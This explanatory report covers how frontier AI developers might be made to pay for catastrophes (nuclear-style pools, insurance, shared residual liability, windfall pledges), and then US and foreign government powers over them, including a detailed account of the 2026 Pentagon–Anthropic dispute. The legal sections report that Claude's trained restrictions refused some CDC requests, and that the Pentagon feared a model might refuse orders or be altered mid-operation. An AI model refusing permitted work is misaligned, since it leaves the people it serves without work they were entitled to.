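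Governments usually step in when insurers will not cover a risk. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers excluded terrorism or charged far more to cover it, and Congress agreed to share the losses. The federal government now pays 80 per cent of an insurer's terrorism losses above a deductible, within a yearly cap of $100 billion for the whole programme. It charges nothing in advance, though it can recover some of this money from policyholders afterwards.

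### How the nuclear industry pays

The best-developed model for AI is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which combines insurance, a pool and a cap. Utilities had largely refused to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance, and insurers would not offer it. Under the Act, a plant's owner takes on all liability for nuclear damage to the public and gives up most of its legal defences after a severe release of radiation. In return, the law limits what the owner can owe. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (2025) gives the current amounts:

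| Layer | Who pays | Most it provides | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The operator's own insurance | American Nuclear Insurers, a group of insurance companies | $500 million | $0.5 billion |
| Shared payments | Owners of all 95 reactors in the pool, up to $158.0 million per reactor | $15.0 billion | $15.5 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to $7.9 million more per reactor | $0.75 billion | $16.3 billion |
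| Above the cap | Whoever Congress decides | No set amount | |

If one plant has an accident that does $10 billion of damage, its insurer pays the first $500 million. The remaining $9.5 billion is divided equally among the 95 reactors, at $100 million each, so a company that owns ten reactors elsewhere owes $1 billion for an accident it had no part in.

The owners make these payments only after an accident, so the $15 billion is promised but not set aside. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2023) rule limits the ordinary payment to $24.7 million per reactor per year. Collecting the full amount at that rate would take more than six years, and victims of a very large accident could wait that long. The $500 million of insurance is a lifetime limit for each site, according to American Nuclear Insurers' *Insurance*, so old claims reduce what is left for new ones.

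No accident has ever produced claims large enough to require the shared payments. The largest claims so far came from the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, for which insurers paid about $71 million, including legal costs. Adjusters quickly gave evacuated families cash for living expenses, and the families returned several thousand dollars they hadn't used, as the adjusters had asked. But the last lawsuit didn't end until 2003.

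Nuclear operators owe nothing beyond $16.3 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) notes that Congress must approve any further payment and that the Act does not specify where the money would come from. Victims can't claim on their own insurance either, because all American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents.

The government gives a fuller guarantee to contractors that run the Department of Energy's nuclear sites. It pays what they owe for an accident, up to $16.6 billion. It can also fine them for breaking safety rules, and managers who knowingly and wilfully break the rules can face criminal penalties. These penalties are sensible because a company that will never pay for an accident needs some other reason to avoid one.

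### Who inspects the reactors

Nuclear operators check on each other's plants. Sharing the cost of accidents gives them a reason to do so, but it probably explains only a small part of this behavior. Congress introduced the shared payments in 1975, at no more than $5 million per reactor, and they did not prevent the Three Mile Island accident four years later.

The accident itself changed the industry's behaviour. The public turned against nuclear power, regulators imposed costly new rules, and operators realised that one badly run plant could ruin them all. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, grades them and spreads good practice. They also formed Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer, meaning that its customers own it.

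The institute has power over a reluctant operator because an operator that refused its inspections could lose the insurance it needs to keep running. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires each site to carry at least $1.06 billion of insurance for cleaning up its own premises, and only the mutual sells it. The mutual insures only members of the institute and uses the institute's inspections in setting premiums. In one case, the institute passed damaging information about a plant's owner to the regulator, and the owner's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

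AI developers also depend on each other's reputations, but they do not need a licence that requires insurance, so an inspector from a similar institute would have much less power over them.

### What the cap subsidises

Critics call the cap an unjustified subsidy because it spares nuclear operators the cost of the worst accidents. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. If an accident at one American reactor did $90 billion of damage, the industry would pay $16.3 billion, and taxpayers or victims would bear the remaining $73.7 billion.

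The value of the subsidy depends on how likely such an accident is. If the yearly chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected uncovered damage is $737,000 per reactor per year. At 1 in 10,000, it is $7.4 million, nearly five times the $1.5 million an average site pays for insurance. Fukushima involved three reactors, and the Congressional Research Service calculates that a similar American accident would have a liability limit of $47.8 billion, which would still leave about $42 billion uncovered.

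Supporters reply that ordinary lawsuits might pay less and take longer, and a single utility would indeed go bankrupt long before it had paid $16.3 billion. But the pool also reduces what the responsible company loses. A utility that owned one reactor could lose everything it had without the Act, but under the Act it owes about $166 million towards the shared bill, the same as the owner of another, well-run reactor. The responsible utility would also lose its plant, which is probably a stronger reason to be careful, but an AI developer might keep its data centre and even its model.

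An AI version of the nuclear pool would have far fewer members. Six frontier developers could match it by pledging $2.5 billion each, which the richest could pay from cash they already hold. To cover a $5 trillion disaster, each would have to pay about $833 billion.

### When insurers make companies safer

Insurance can make a company less careful because someone else will pay for its mistakes, a problem that economists call moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* asks when insurers' checks do enough to outweigh it. Its author, Cristian Trout, works for a company that insures AI, though that company did not fund the research. He finds that insurers are most likely to reduce harm when:

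- the law makes it clear who is liable, preferably without proof of fault;
- the insurer specialises in the industry, or its customers own it;
- the insurer has few competitors that could free-ride on its safety research and undercut its prices;
- a single loss would be so large that the insurer cannot simply wait for claims and then adjust its prices.

If victims had to prove negligence, an insurer that covered every developer could reduce its losses by keeping the whole industry's standards low, because courts compare a company's conduct with that of its rivals. Even in nuclear law, American courts still disagree about whether operators that follow federal safety rules can be liable under state law (National Law Review, *Supreme Court Leaves Door Open to State-Law-Based Tort Liability for Nuclear Licensees*, 2026).

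Nuclear insurers have judged the risk of reactor accidents well. According to a 1981 study, their premiums implied serious damage to a reactor's core about once in 400 years of operation, while the government's leading estimate was once in 20,000 years. Later accident data supported the insurers' estimate.

Cyber insurers also coped with large losses. The NotPetya attack of 2017 cost insurers about $3 billion, yet that year American cyber insurers paid out only 32 per cent of what they collected in premiums. Insurers did much worse with dangers they hadn't thought about. Before September 2001, they included terrorism in ordinary business policies for free. The attacks that month cost them $32.5 billion, and the price of each dollar of cover for Chicago's O'Hare airport then rose more than 275-fold.

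Most of this evidence shows that insurers can stay profitable, not that they make their customers safer. Cyber insurers made money partly by excluding the worst attacks. The fuel-tank study is better evidence because it counted leaks, but a petrol station's risks are familiar and an inspector knows what a sound tank looks like. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argue from the record of cyber insurance that insurers will struggle to tell a careful AI developer from a careless one. Trout concedes much of this but answers that insurers can still charge larger developers more and refuse cover to a company that skips a basic precaution.

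### What an AI developer can buy

Developers can already insure against some ordinary accidents. A policy for technology errors might pay if a model gives a customer wrong information or puts a bug in the customer's code, and a general liability policy might pay if a model inside a machine injures someone. Start-ups such as Armilla and Testudo, and large insurers including Munich Re and Chubb, have begun to sell insurance specifically for AI.

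Other insurers are becoming less willing to cover AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. Older policies often do not mention AI, and courts tend to read unclear wording in the customer's favour, so an insurer may have covered AI without meaning to.

Catastrophes are nearly uninsurable at present. Existing policies almost always exclude acts of war, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, which are among the worst things an AI model might help to cause. The cover available is also small compared with the possible losses. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of its sources put the figure lower. Trout thinks that no company in any industry can buy more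 than about $20 billion. All American property and liability insurers together had about $1.1 trillion of spare capital in 2023, so paying for the $5 trillion disaster would bankrupt them.

### Should insurance be compulsory?

California, New York and Illinois do not require frontier developers to carry insurance. Trout proposes requiring a few leading developers to buy at least $2 billion of coverage for named catastrophic risks. Insurers could not exclude biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure. Developers also could not buy the policy from a captive, an insurance company they own, because a captive has little reason to challenge its parent.

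He expects normal insurers to refuse. The insurers he spoke to would charge perhaps 6 to 10 per cent of the limit each year for a few hundred million dollars of cover, which is at least twenty times the nuclear rate. He doubts they would cover much more than $500 million. He would therefore encourage the developers to form a mutual, as the nuclear operators did. If the developers did not form one, the government could force insurance companies to create a joint insurer, which would cost the developers more.

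A $2 billion insurance policy would cover only 0.04 per cent of a $5 trillion disaster. The premium would also be easy to afford. At 10 per cent, it would be $200 million a year, little more than one day of Anthropic's recent revenue. Trout was surprised to conclude that inability to pay is not the main problem at the largest companies. He tested whether they could survive a $20 billion bill and, in 2025, was unsure about Anthropic. By late 2026, Anthropic had more than ten times that amount in cash.

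The main benefit would be a specialised inspector that could refuse cover. Trout thinks competition leads developers to neglect research on rare disasters, and a mutual could do this research for all of them. But the benefit depends on a law that stops developers from training or releasing models without cover. Like a judgment-proof developer, the insurer would have no financial reason to limit a disaster once the damage passed $2 billion.

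### Making rivals pay

Much more money becomes available if developers guarantee each other's debts. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that when a developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay, the other frontier developers must cover the rest. He takes the idea from the state associations that protect policyholders when an insurer fails and bill the surviving insurers. Each developer's share would reflect its riskiness, which a formula could estimate from its computing power, model size and AI revenue.

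In a hypothetical example with four companies, Company D causes $300 billion of damage but can pay only $30 billion, so the other three divide the remaining $270 billion in proportion to their risk scores.

| Company | Most it could pay | Risk score | Bill for D's disaster | Left afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $400 billion | 40 | $120 billion | $280 billion |
| B | $200 billion | 30 | $90 billion | $110 billion |
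| C | $80 billion | 20 | $60 billion | $20 billion |
| D | $30 billion | 10 | $30 billion | Nothing |

The victims receive ten times what D could have paid alone. If A instead caused $1 trillion of damage, it would pay $400 billion and the others $310 billion. All four companies would be bankrupt, and the victims would still be $290 billion short.

**Rivals would have a reason to watch each other.** If D's disaster has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, A, B and C together now expect to lose $2.7 billion a year because of D. If a team of inspectors could cut the chance to 0.9 per cent, A would save $120 million a year, B $90 million and C $60 million. If the inspectors cost $100 million a year, A would pay for them alone. If they cost $200 million, none of the three companies would pay for them alone, although together the companies would save $270 million. The companies would need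 a way to split the cost, and Friedman suggests mutual insurers like those that many large American law firms own.

D's own incentives have not improved, because it still cannot lose more than $30 billion. It also has strong reason to keep competitors' inspectors away from its research. Friedman would add an exemption from antitrust law so that developers could agree on safety practices, but this would only permit D to co-operate, so the law would also have to give the inspectors a right of entry.

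In *Guaranty Funds and Risk-Taking* (1997), Soon-Jae Lee, David Mayers and Clifford Smith found that investor-owned insurers made riskier investments after states set up the insurance associations that Friedman uses as a model. Those associations generally charged insurers by the volume of their business, not their riskiness, so Friedman's scheme might work better. He argues that developers will watch their rivals more closely if they fear those rivals have grown reckless, which is plausible only if they are able to watch them.

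A shared industry fund must penalize careful companies to some extent, since the companies that pay are the ones that didn't cause the disaster. Banks already face this problem. After Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in 2023, the US deposit insurer charged about 114 larger banking groups an estimated $16.3 billion, including $2.9 billion from JPMorgan Chase.

Friedman says safer developers would owe less, but computing power and revenue mostly measure size. If C doubled its spending on safety, its risk score would stay at 20 and it would still owe $60 billion. A discount for passing independent tests would reward care better, but someone would have to design tests that companies could not easily game.

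The mutual could protect the largest companies from new competitors. A hypothetical newcomer, E, worth $5 billion and with a risk score of 2, would owe about $5.9 billion for D's disaster, which would bankrupt it. Few investors would back E on those terms. If the established companies ran the mutual, they could also set entry standards that suited themselves.

Exempting newcomers creates a different problem, because a small company can train a dangerous model. Nuclear law exempts reactors below 100 megawatts from the shared payments. The Congressional Research Service describes a planned design with up to six such reactors at one plant, which together would need at most $74 million of insurance. A fairer rule would include every frontier developer but cap each one's payment at a fixed fraction of its value, although the victims of a very large disaster would then receive less.

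Friedman also considers whether the company at fault should have to go bankrupt before its rivals pay. This would give it the strongest reason to be careful. But he worries that its collapse could interrupt important safety research or let a less scrupulous buyer acquire its technology. He therefore suggests alternatives, such as having rivals pay at a fixed trigger and treating their money as a loan that the company must repay. These alternatives would weaken the incentive to be careful, which is the scheme's best feature. A court can let a bankrupt company keep operating under supervision, so its owners can lose everything while the safety work continues.

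The pool could also shrink when victims needed it. An AI catastrophe would probably reduce the value of every AI company, including those that had to pay. Some of them also own shares in each other. If OpenAI caused the disaster, Microsoft could lose an investment worth hundreds of billions of dollars at the same time as it had to pay its share of the damage.

### Sharing profits with the public

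*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that AI developers sign a binding promise to donate part of any extraordinarily large profits. Its illustrative schedule starts when a company's yearly profit exceeds 0.1 per cent of world output, now about $120 billion. The company would donate 1 per cent of profits between that level and 1 per cent of world output, 20 per cent of profits between 1 and 10 per cent of world output, and 50 per cent of profits above that. A company with a yearly profit of $200 billion would owe $800 million.

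Stock pledges, such as those of Anthropic's founders, work similarly, as does the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI. If the Foundation still holds about 26 per cent, its stake is worth $325 billion at the company's latest valuation and could pay for a great deal of medical research or pandemic preparation.

These promises are meant to spread the benefits if AI makes a few companies immensely rich, and they do little to prevent a catastrophe. A developer owes nothing under the Windfall Clause unless it makes enormous profits, so a company ruined by a disaster would owe nothing. Giving up 1 per cent of very high profits also hardly reduces the reward for being the first to build advanced AI. Owning shares in a developer can even give a charity such as the OpenAI Foundation a reason to want the next model sooner.

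Shares are a poor way to compensate people for harm, as PG&E's wildfire victims found. If a developer's model caused a catastrophe, its shares would probably collapse before anyone could sell them to pay claims. A charity that owns shares in the developer and wants to help victims would do better to sell some beforehand and buy assets that would keep their value, such as government bonds. It would then have a reserve, though nobody could force it to spend the money on victims unless its rules required it.

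### Harm that nobody can pay for

Compensation only works if most of the world survives. An engineered virus that killed a tenth of the population would also kill insurers' staff, close courts and destroy much of the wealth that any fund could pay from. Money would still help the survivors, but a government would have to raise it from a ruined economy.

Human extinction would leave nobody to pay or receive compensation. Trout suggests that governments could still charge developers a premium for disasters that no insurer will cover and spend the money on safety. This would in effect be a tax on dangerous work. It could discourage a developer from taking a risk, but only if officials could estimate that risk and collect the money before a disaster.

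## What governments can order a developer to do

Charging developers for disasters that no insurer will cover would require a new law, but the US government already has several national security powers over them. It can exclude a company from defence work, make it fill government orders first, stop it from serving foreigners and set security rules for anyone who handles secrets. Congress created these powers to supply the armed forces and to keep technology from rivals, so they are not well suited to making AI safer. In 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic from its supply chain after the company refused to drop two restrictions on the use of its models.

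| Power | What it can make a developer do | Can it demand more safety? | Can it demand fewer restrictions? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing and excluding suppliers | Accept the government's terms or lose its business | Yes, as a condition of sale | Yes, as a condition of sale |
| Priority orders (Defense Production Act) | Fill government orders before anyone else's | Slightly, by ordering security work or tests | Possibly |
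| Information demands (Defense Production Act) | Hand over records and test results | Disclosure only | No |
| Export controls | Get a licence before giving foreigners a controlled model | Yes, mainly against theft | Only by bargaining over a licence |
| Conditions on classified work | Vet staff, secure premises, report breaches | Yes, for that work | Not directly |

### Orders to deliver

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies accept contracts that promote national defence and fill those contracts before other customers' orders. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. The Act's main powers expire unless Congress keeps renewing them.

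Suppose the Pentagon used the Act to order a year's access to Claude, Anthropic's family of models, for its intelligence analysts. Anthropic already sells that service, so it would have to accept, even if other customers had to wait for computing power. It would have a better case against an order for Claude without any usage restrictions. Commerce Department rules let a supplier reject a priority order if it doesn't supply the item or if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic would argue that the restrictions are part of its regular terms. The Pentagon would reply that it wants the same model with two sentences removed from the contract.

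If Anthropic had trained the restriction into the model, the government would have to order the company to make a different product, which would require a broader reading of the Act. Courts have not settled either question.

A developer that obeys such an order also gets some protection from lawsuits, because under the Act nobody is liable for damages that result from complying with the order. If the Pentagon compelled Anthropic to supply an unrestricted model and the model killed the wrong people, their families might have no claim against the company.

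Priority orders are poorly suited to stopping a dangerous model because they are meant to get things delivered. The Act's power to demand information is more useful for safety. In October 2023 President Biden used it in an executive order requiring developers training models with more than 10^26 operations to tell the government how they protected their weights and to report the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished its rule on regular reports. While the power remains in force, a later president could make the same demand without a new statute. The power would let officials learn about an alarming test result, but not order the company to act on it.

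### Orders not to share

Export controls let the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends controlled technology abroad or shares it with a foreign national inside the United States. The department can impose this requirement on a single company by letter. Congress exempted these decisions from most of the court review that agency decisions usually receive, so a company that thinks a letter is unwise has few grounds to challenge it unless officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. In June 2026, such an order led Anthropic to shut down two models worldwide.

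A government can attach safety conditions to a licence. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models and set security standards for the data centres that would hold them. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May, before companies had to comply. The rule would have made the weights harder to steal, but it would not have made the models safer for Americans to use. Export rules generally do not cover information that anyone can download, so a developer that publishes its weights avoids controls that apply to a more careful rival that keeps its weights private.

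Officials can bargain over licences too. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences. An administration could similarly press a developer to loosen its terms in return for a licence, though no export statute entitles the government to looser terms.

### Terms of government work

A company that wants classified contracts needs a security clearance for its facilities. It must vet the staff who handle secrets, limit foreign influence over the work, watch for disloyal insiders and report breaches. These are sensible precautions against spies, but they cover only the people, premises and systems involved in classified work. A developer could follow all of them and still train its next model on ordinary commercial computers with weaker protection.

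The government can also ask for more safety in its contracts. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth instead used contracts to obtain fewer restrictions. On 9 January 2026, he instructed the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

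### Anthropic's two restrictions

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) states that the Pentagon gave Anthropic top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Throughout, Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could select and attack targets by itself.

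In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with information about Americans. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

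On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats seem inconsistent, since together they imply that Claude is both too dangerous to use and too important to do without.

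Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He made the formal designation on 3 March, relying on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei. The following morning Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

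Losing its own contract with the Pentagon would hardly have hurt Anthropic, since the contract was worth little more than a day of the company's third-quarter revenue. Hegseth's boycott was a much greater threat, because every defence contractor would have had to choose between using Claude and working for the military. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and the company estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. A start-up in a similar dispute might have gone out of business before it got a ruling.

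### Two statutes, two rulings

Hegseth had used two procurement laws. Challenges under one of them, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, must go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to sue twice. It won one case and lost the other.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin | 25 September 2026, two judges to one |
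| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute does not require it beforehand | Required beforehand, unless national security is urgent |
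| Free speech | Unlawful retaliation for public criticism | No retaliation; Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Due process | Denied | Satisfied |
| Result | Designation struck down | Exclusion upheld |

Lin held that § 3252 concerns covert attacks, such as hidden malicious code, not suppliers who openly insist on contract terms. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new version first. The government did not contest this evidence, and argued instead that it could no longer trust the company. Lin thought this distrust had more to do with Anthropic's statements to the press than with sabotage.

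Lin also found that Hegseth had failed to explain, as the statute requires, why milder measures would not work. Government lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for the boycott of Anthropic's other business. But Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's directive violated the separation of powers, and she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit took a different view in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk and had excluded it because Anthropic would not accept a term the department considered essential. The judges had also deferred to the Pentagon in April, when they refused to suspend the exclusion during the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they described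 Anthropic's likely losses as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" and did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war.

The different statutes explain much of the disagreement, but the two courts also came to opposite conclusions about why the Pentagon had acted. An argument the government made in California weakens the D.C. Circuit's view that the problem was a contract term. Its lawyers said the Pentagon would worry about Anthropic secretly altering its models whatever the contract allowed. Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the punishment by signing.

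The courts also disagreed about notice. Lin relied on an August decision about Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker, in which the D.C. Circuit itself said that the government should normally warn a company before labelling it a security threat. Five weeks later, the majority in Anthropic's case accepted notice after the fact. Anthropic had a chance to respond, and *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the Pentagon reaffirmed its decision on 3 June. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in The Vanguard USA, the majority reasoned that an earlier hearing "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. This standard is troubling because it weakens an official's duty to hear from a company first when he has already firmly made up his mind.

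### Why training counted as manipulation

According to Anthropic's later petition, the majority read "otherwise manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". Under that definition, a supplier's motive does not matter. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, such as helping to make biological weapons, and to follow a written set of values it calls a constitution. Through this training, Anthropic controls how Claude behaves after the government has bought it. If Claude refuses an order because of the training, Anthropic has in effect denied the government a function it wanted.

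The majority noted that trained restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The California record describes one such incident in 2025, when Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency, which was using the ordinary commercial version, to fix the problem. The military had a separate version with fewer restrictions.

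Judge Karen Henderson dissented over whether the statute's definition covers Anthropic. Her side has a good argument from the text. Judges often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the items before it, and sabotage, malicious functions and data extraction all suggest hostile conduct. "Manipulate" would then mean something like tampering, and a supplier that openly tells its customer what a product will not do has not tampered with the product.

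The statute's text also supports the majority's reading. Congress wrote "any person" in § 4713, although it had used "an adversary" in the older law. It also attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, which suggests that the others do not require malice.

One weakness in the majority's reasoning is that the two disputed restrictions were in the contract. Lin found that Anthropic could not technically enforce them or see how the Pentagon used Claude. The restrictions trained into Claude were separate, and the Pentagon could test for those before installing a model. Claude's general values might still lead it to refuse some surveillance or weapons work, but that is a prediction about the model's behaviour, which the contract could not settle.

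The definition could cover nearly every frontier model, since the leading developers all train their models to refuse some requests. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain. Before excluding a supplier, an official must still find that doing so is necessary for national security and that no milder measure would work. But if courts defer heavily to those findings, the definition was suppliers' main protection.

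### Why the Pentagon objects

A commander needs to know before a battle what a weapon will do. Ordinary software usually follows fixed instructions, but a model trained on broad values has to interpret those values in situations its developers did not anticipate. Even if it follows a thousand orders in testing, it may refuse the next one. If it refuses at the wrong moment, soldiers may die, even if the supplier meant well.

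The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. It argued that a supplier able to withhold, alter or set conditions on a critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage, and that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a later brief used Anthropic's own warnings about frontier AI against the company. A developer that publicly warns its technology may become uncontrollable is in a weak position to assure the Pentagon that there is no cause for concern.

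Declining to buy Claude might not solve the Pentagon's problem either, because a contractor could build Claude into a system that the military then depends on. Michael pressed this point on CNBC the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, asking who was in the department's supply chain "besides weapons developers" (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). If Anthropic will not let those companies use Claude for their work, the Pentagon has good reason to keep Claude out of their products.

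These arguments justify excluding Claude from systems where a refusal could be fatal, but not ordering a contractor to stop using it for payroll, as Hegseth's boycott did. Michael also told CNBC that Anthropic's terms prohibited weapons development and battlefield management, a much broader list than the two restrictions in the court record. Anthropic refused partly because it considered Claude too unreliable to choose human targets. That is a manufacturer's safety warning, even if the customer would rather decide for itself.

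It took little to damage the Pentagon's trust in Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit's majority said that a dispute over an overseas military operation left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. In Lin's account, an unnamed Anthropic executive had asked a software supplier about Claude's use in the operation. Nothing in the record showed that Anthropic tried to stop it, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the exclusion that the company had no objection. A military planner could reasonably find the question worrying, but treating it as evidence of a security threat will discourage other suppliers from asking similar questions.

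### What a company may still refuse

Together, the rulings let the Pentagon refuse a supplier's safety conditions and keep that supplier's product out of work done for the department. Neither court ordered Anthropic to remove a restriction, and the rulings do not stop it from setting the same conditions for everyone else. The courts did not decide whether the Defense Production Act could force Anthropic to supply an unrestricted model, because Hegseth threatened to use the Act but never did.

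Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that the exclusion under § 4713 stayed in force after the California ruling. Defence contractors therefore cannot use Claude in their work for the Pentagon, but they can use it in other work. In April, news reports said that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos, Anthropic's model with advanced hacking skills. Michael himself had called Mythos "a separate national security moment". Given these exceptions, the exclusion looks more like a source of bargaining power than protection from a saboteur.

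Anthropic kept its restrictions and then raised more money in a share sale than any company had before. A large developer with many other customers can evidently afford to refuse the Pentagon. A developer that depends on military contracts may not be able to, and when the Pentagon asks it to remove a restriction, it will know what happened to Anthropic.

The two restrictions in this case are imperfect examples of a company defending global security. Mass surveillance threatens liberty, but it falls outside the narrow definition of global security. Autonomous weapons come closer to meeting it, because a model that misidentifies targets could kill many people before anyone intervened. The D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate" matters more for restrictions on biological weapons. Military scientists developing defences against a pathogen might sincerely want a model that answers every question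 about it. If someone stole that model, the result would be disastrous, and people in countries that had no say in the contract would also be in danger.

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case before all its judges. According to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*, the company argued that the panel had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that could reach any government contractor. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance. That position is hard to reconcile with a definition that could apply to every major AI supplier.

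Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and the court had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November. In California, the government appealed against Lin's temporary order in April, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

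### Powers outside the United States

China's government can require developers both to make their models safer and to loosen restrictions on their use. Companies offering generative AI to the public must pass a security assessment if their services could influence public opinion, and the 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations to support state intelligence work. A Chinese developer that wanted to prevent its model from being used for surveillance would have little chance of winning a case like Anthropic's.

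The European Union leaves national security to its member states, and its AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes. The Commission can therefore order a developer to reduce the risks of a model sold to the public, but not of one built solely for an army. National governments can obtain goods and services in an emergency under their own powers. France, for example, can requisition them when national defence is under threat.

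Britain can bar suppliers from public contracts on national-security grounds, and can block or set conditions on takeovers of AI companies. It can also order communications companies to provide access to users' data. In February 2025, after reports that Britain had given Apple such an order, the company withdrew its strongest encryption for online storage from British customers. Ministers have no specific power to stop the release of a dangerous AI model.

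All these governments have much less power over a developer in San Francisco than the US government does. They can fine it, refuse to buy its models or bar it from their markets, but they cannot send inspectors into its American laboratories without its consent or the US government's help.

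## How international law could reach a private developer

A treaty could oblige the US government to help foreign inspectors, but it could not so easily bind OpenAI or Anthropic, because treaties normally bind only the states that agree to them. Companies cannot join treaties, and no international court hears ordinary claims against them. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) decides disputes between states, and the International Criminal Court tries individuals. States have been much slower to give companies duties under international law than to give them rights, such as the right of foreign investors to take governments to arbitration under more than two thousand investment treaties.

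Governments can use international law to reach a private developer in three ways. They can take responsibility for the company's conduct themselves, promise each other to pass laws that bind it, or write the terms of its liability into a treaty for national courts to apply.

| Approach | Existing model | What an AI developer would have to do | What its home state would have to do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
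| The state answers for the company | Outer Space Treaty | Get a licence and accept continuing supervision | Supervise the company and pay other states for the harm it does |
| The state must pass laws | Chemical Weapons Convention; Security Council Resolution 1540 | Declare large training runs and admit inspectors | Make the worst conduct a crime and let international inspectors in |
| The treaty fixes the company's liability | Paris and Vienna nuclear conventions | Pay for harm without proof of fault, up to a limit, and carry insurance | Make up any shortfall in the insurance, up to the same limit |

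### Answering for a rocket company

Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which wanted to keep private companies out of space, and the United States, which did not. It makes states internationally responsible for their national activities in space, including private ones, and requires "authorization and continuing supervision" of private activities by the appropriate state.

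A 1972 convention added a duty to pay for damage that a space object does on the ground. The duty falls on the state that launched the object, or whose territory was used for the launch, whether or not anyone was careless. When a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million and settled for C$3 million. The United States would also have to pay for damage done by a private American rocket, so it licenses private launches and requires the companies to carry up to $500 million of insurance against claims by outsiders.

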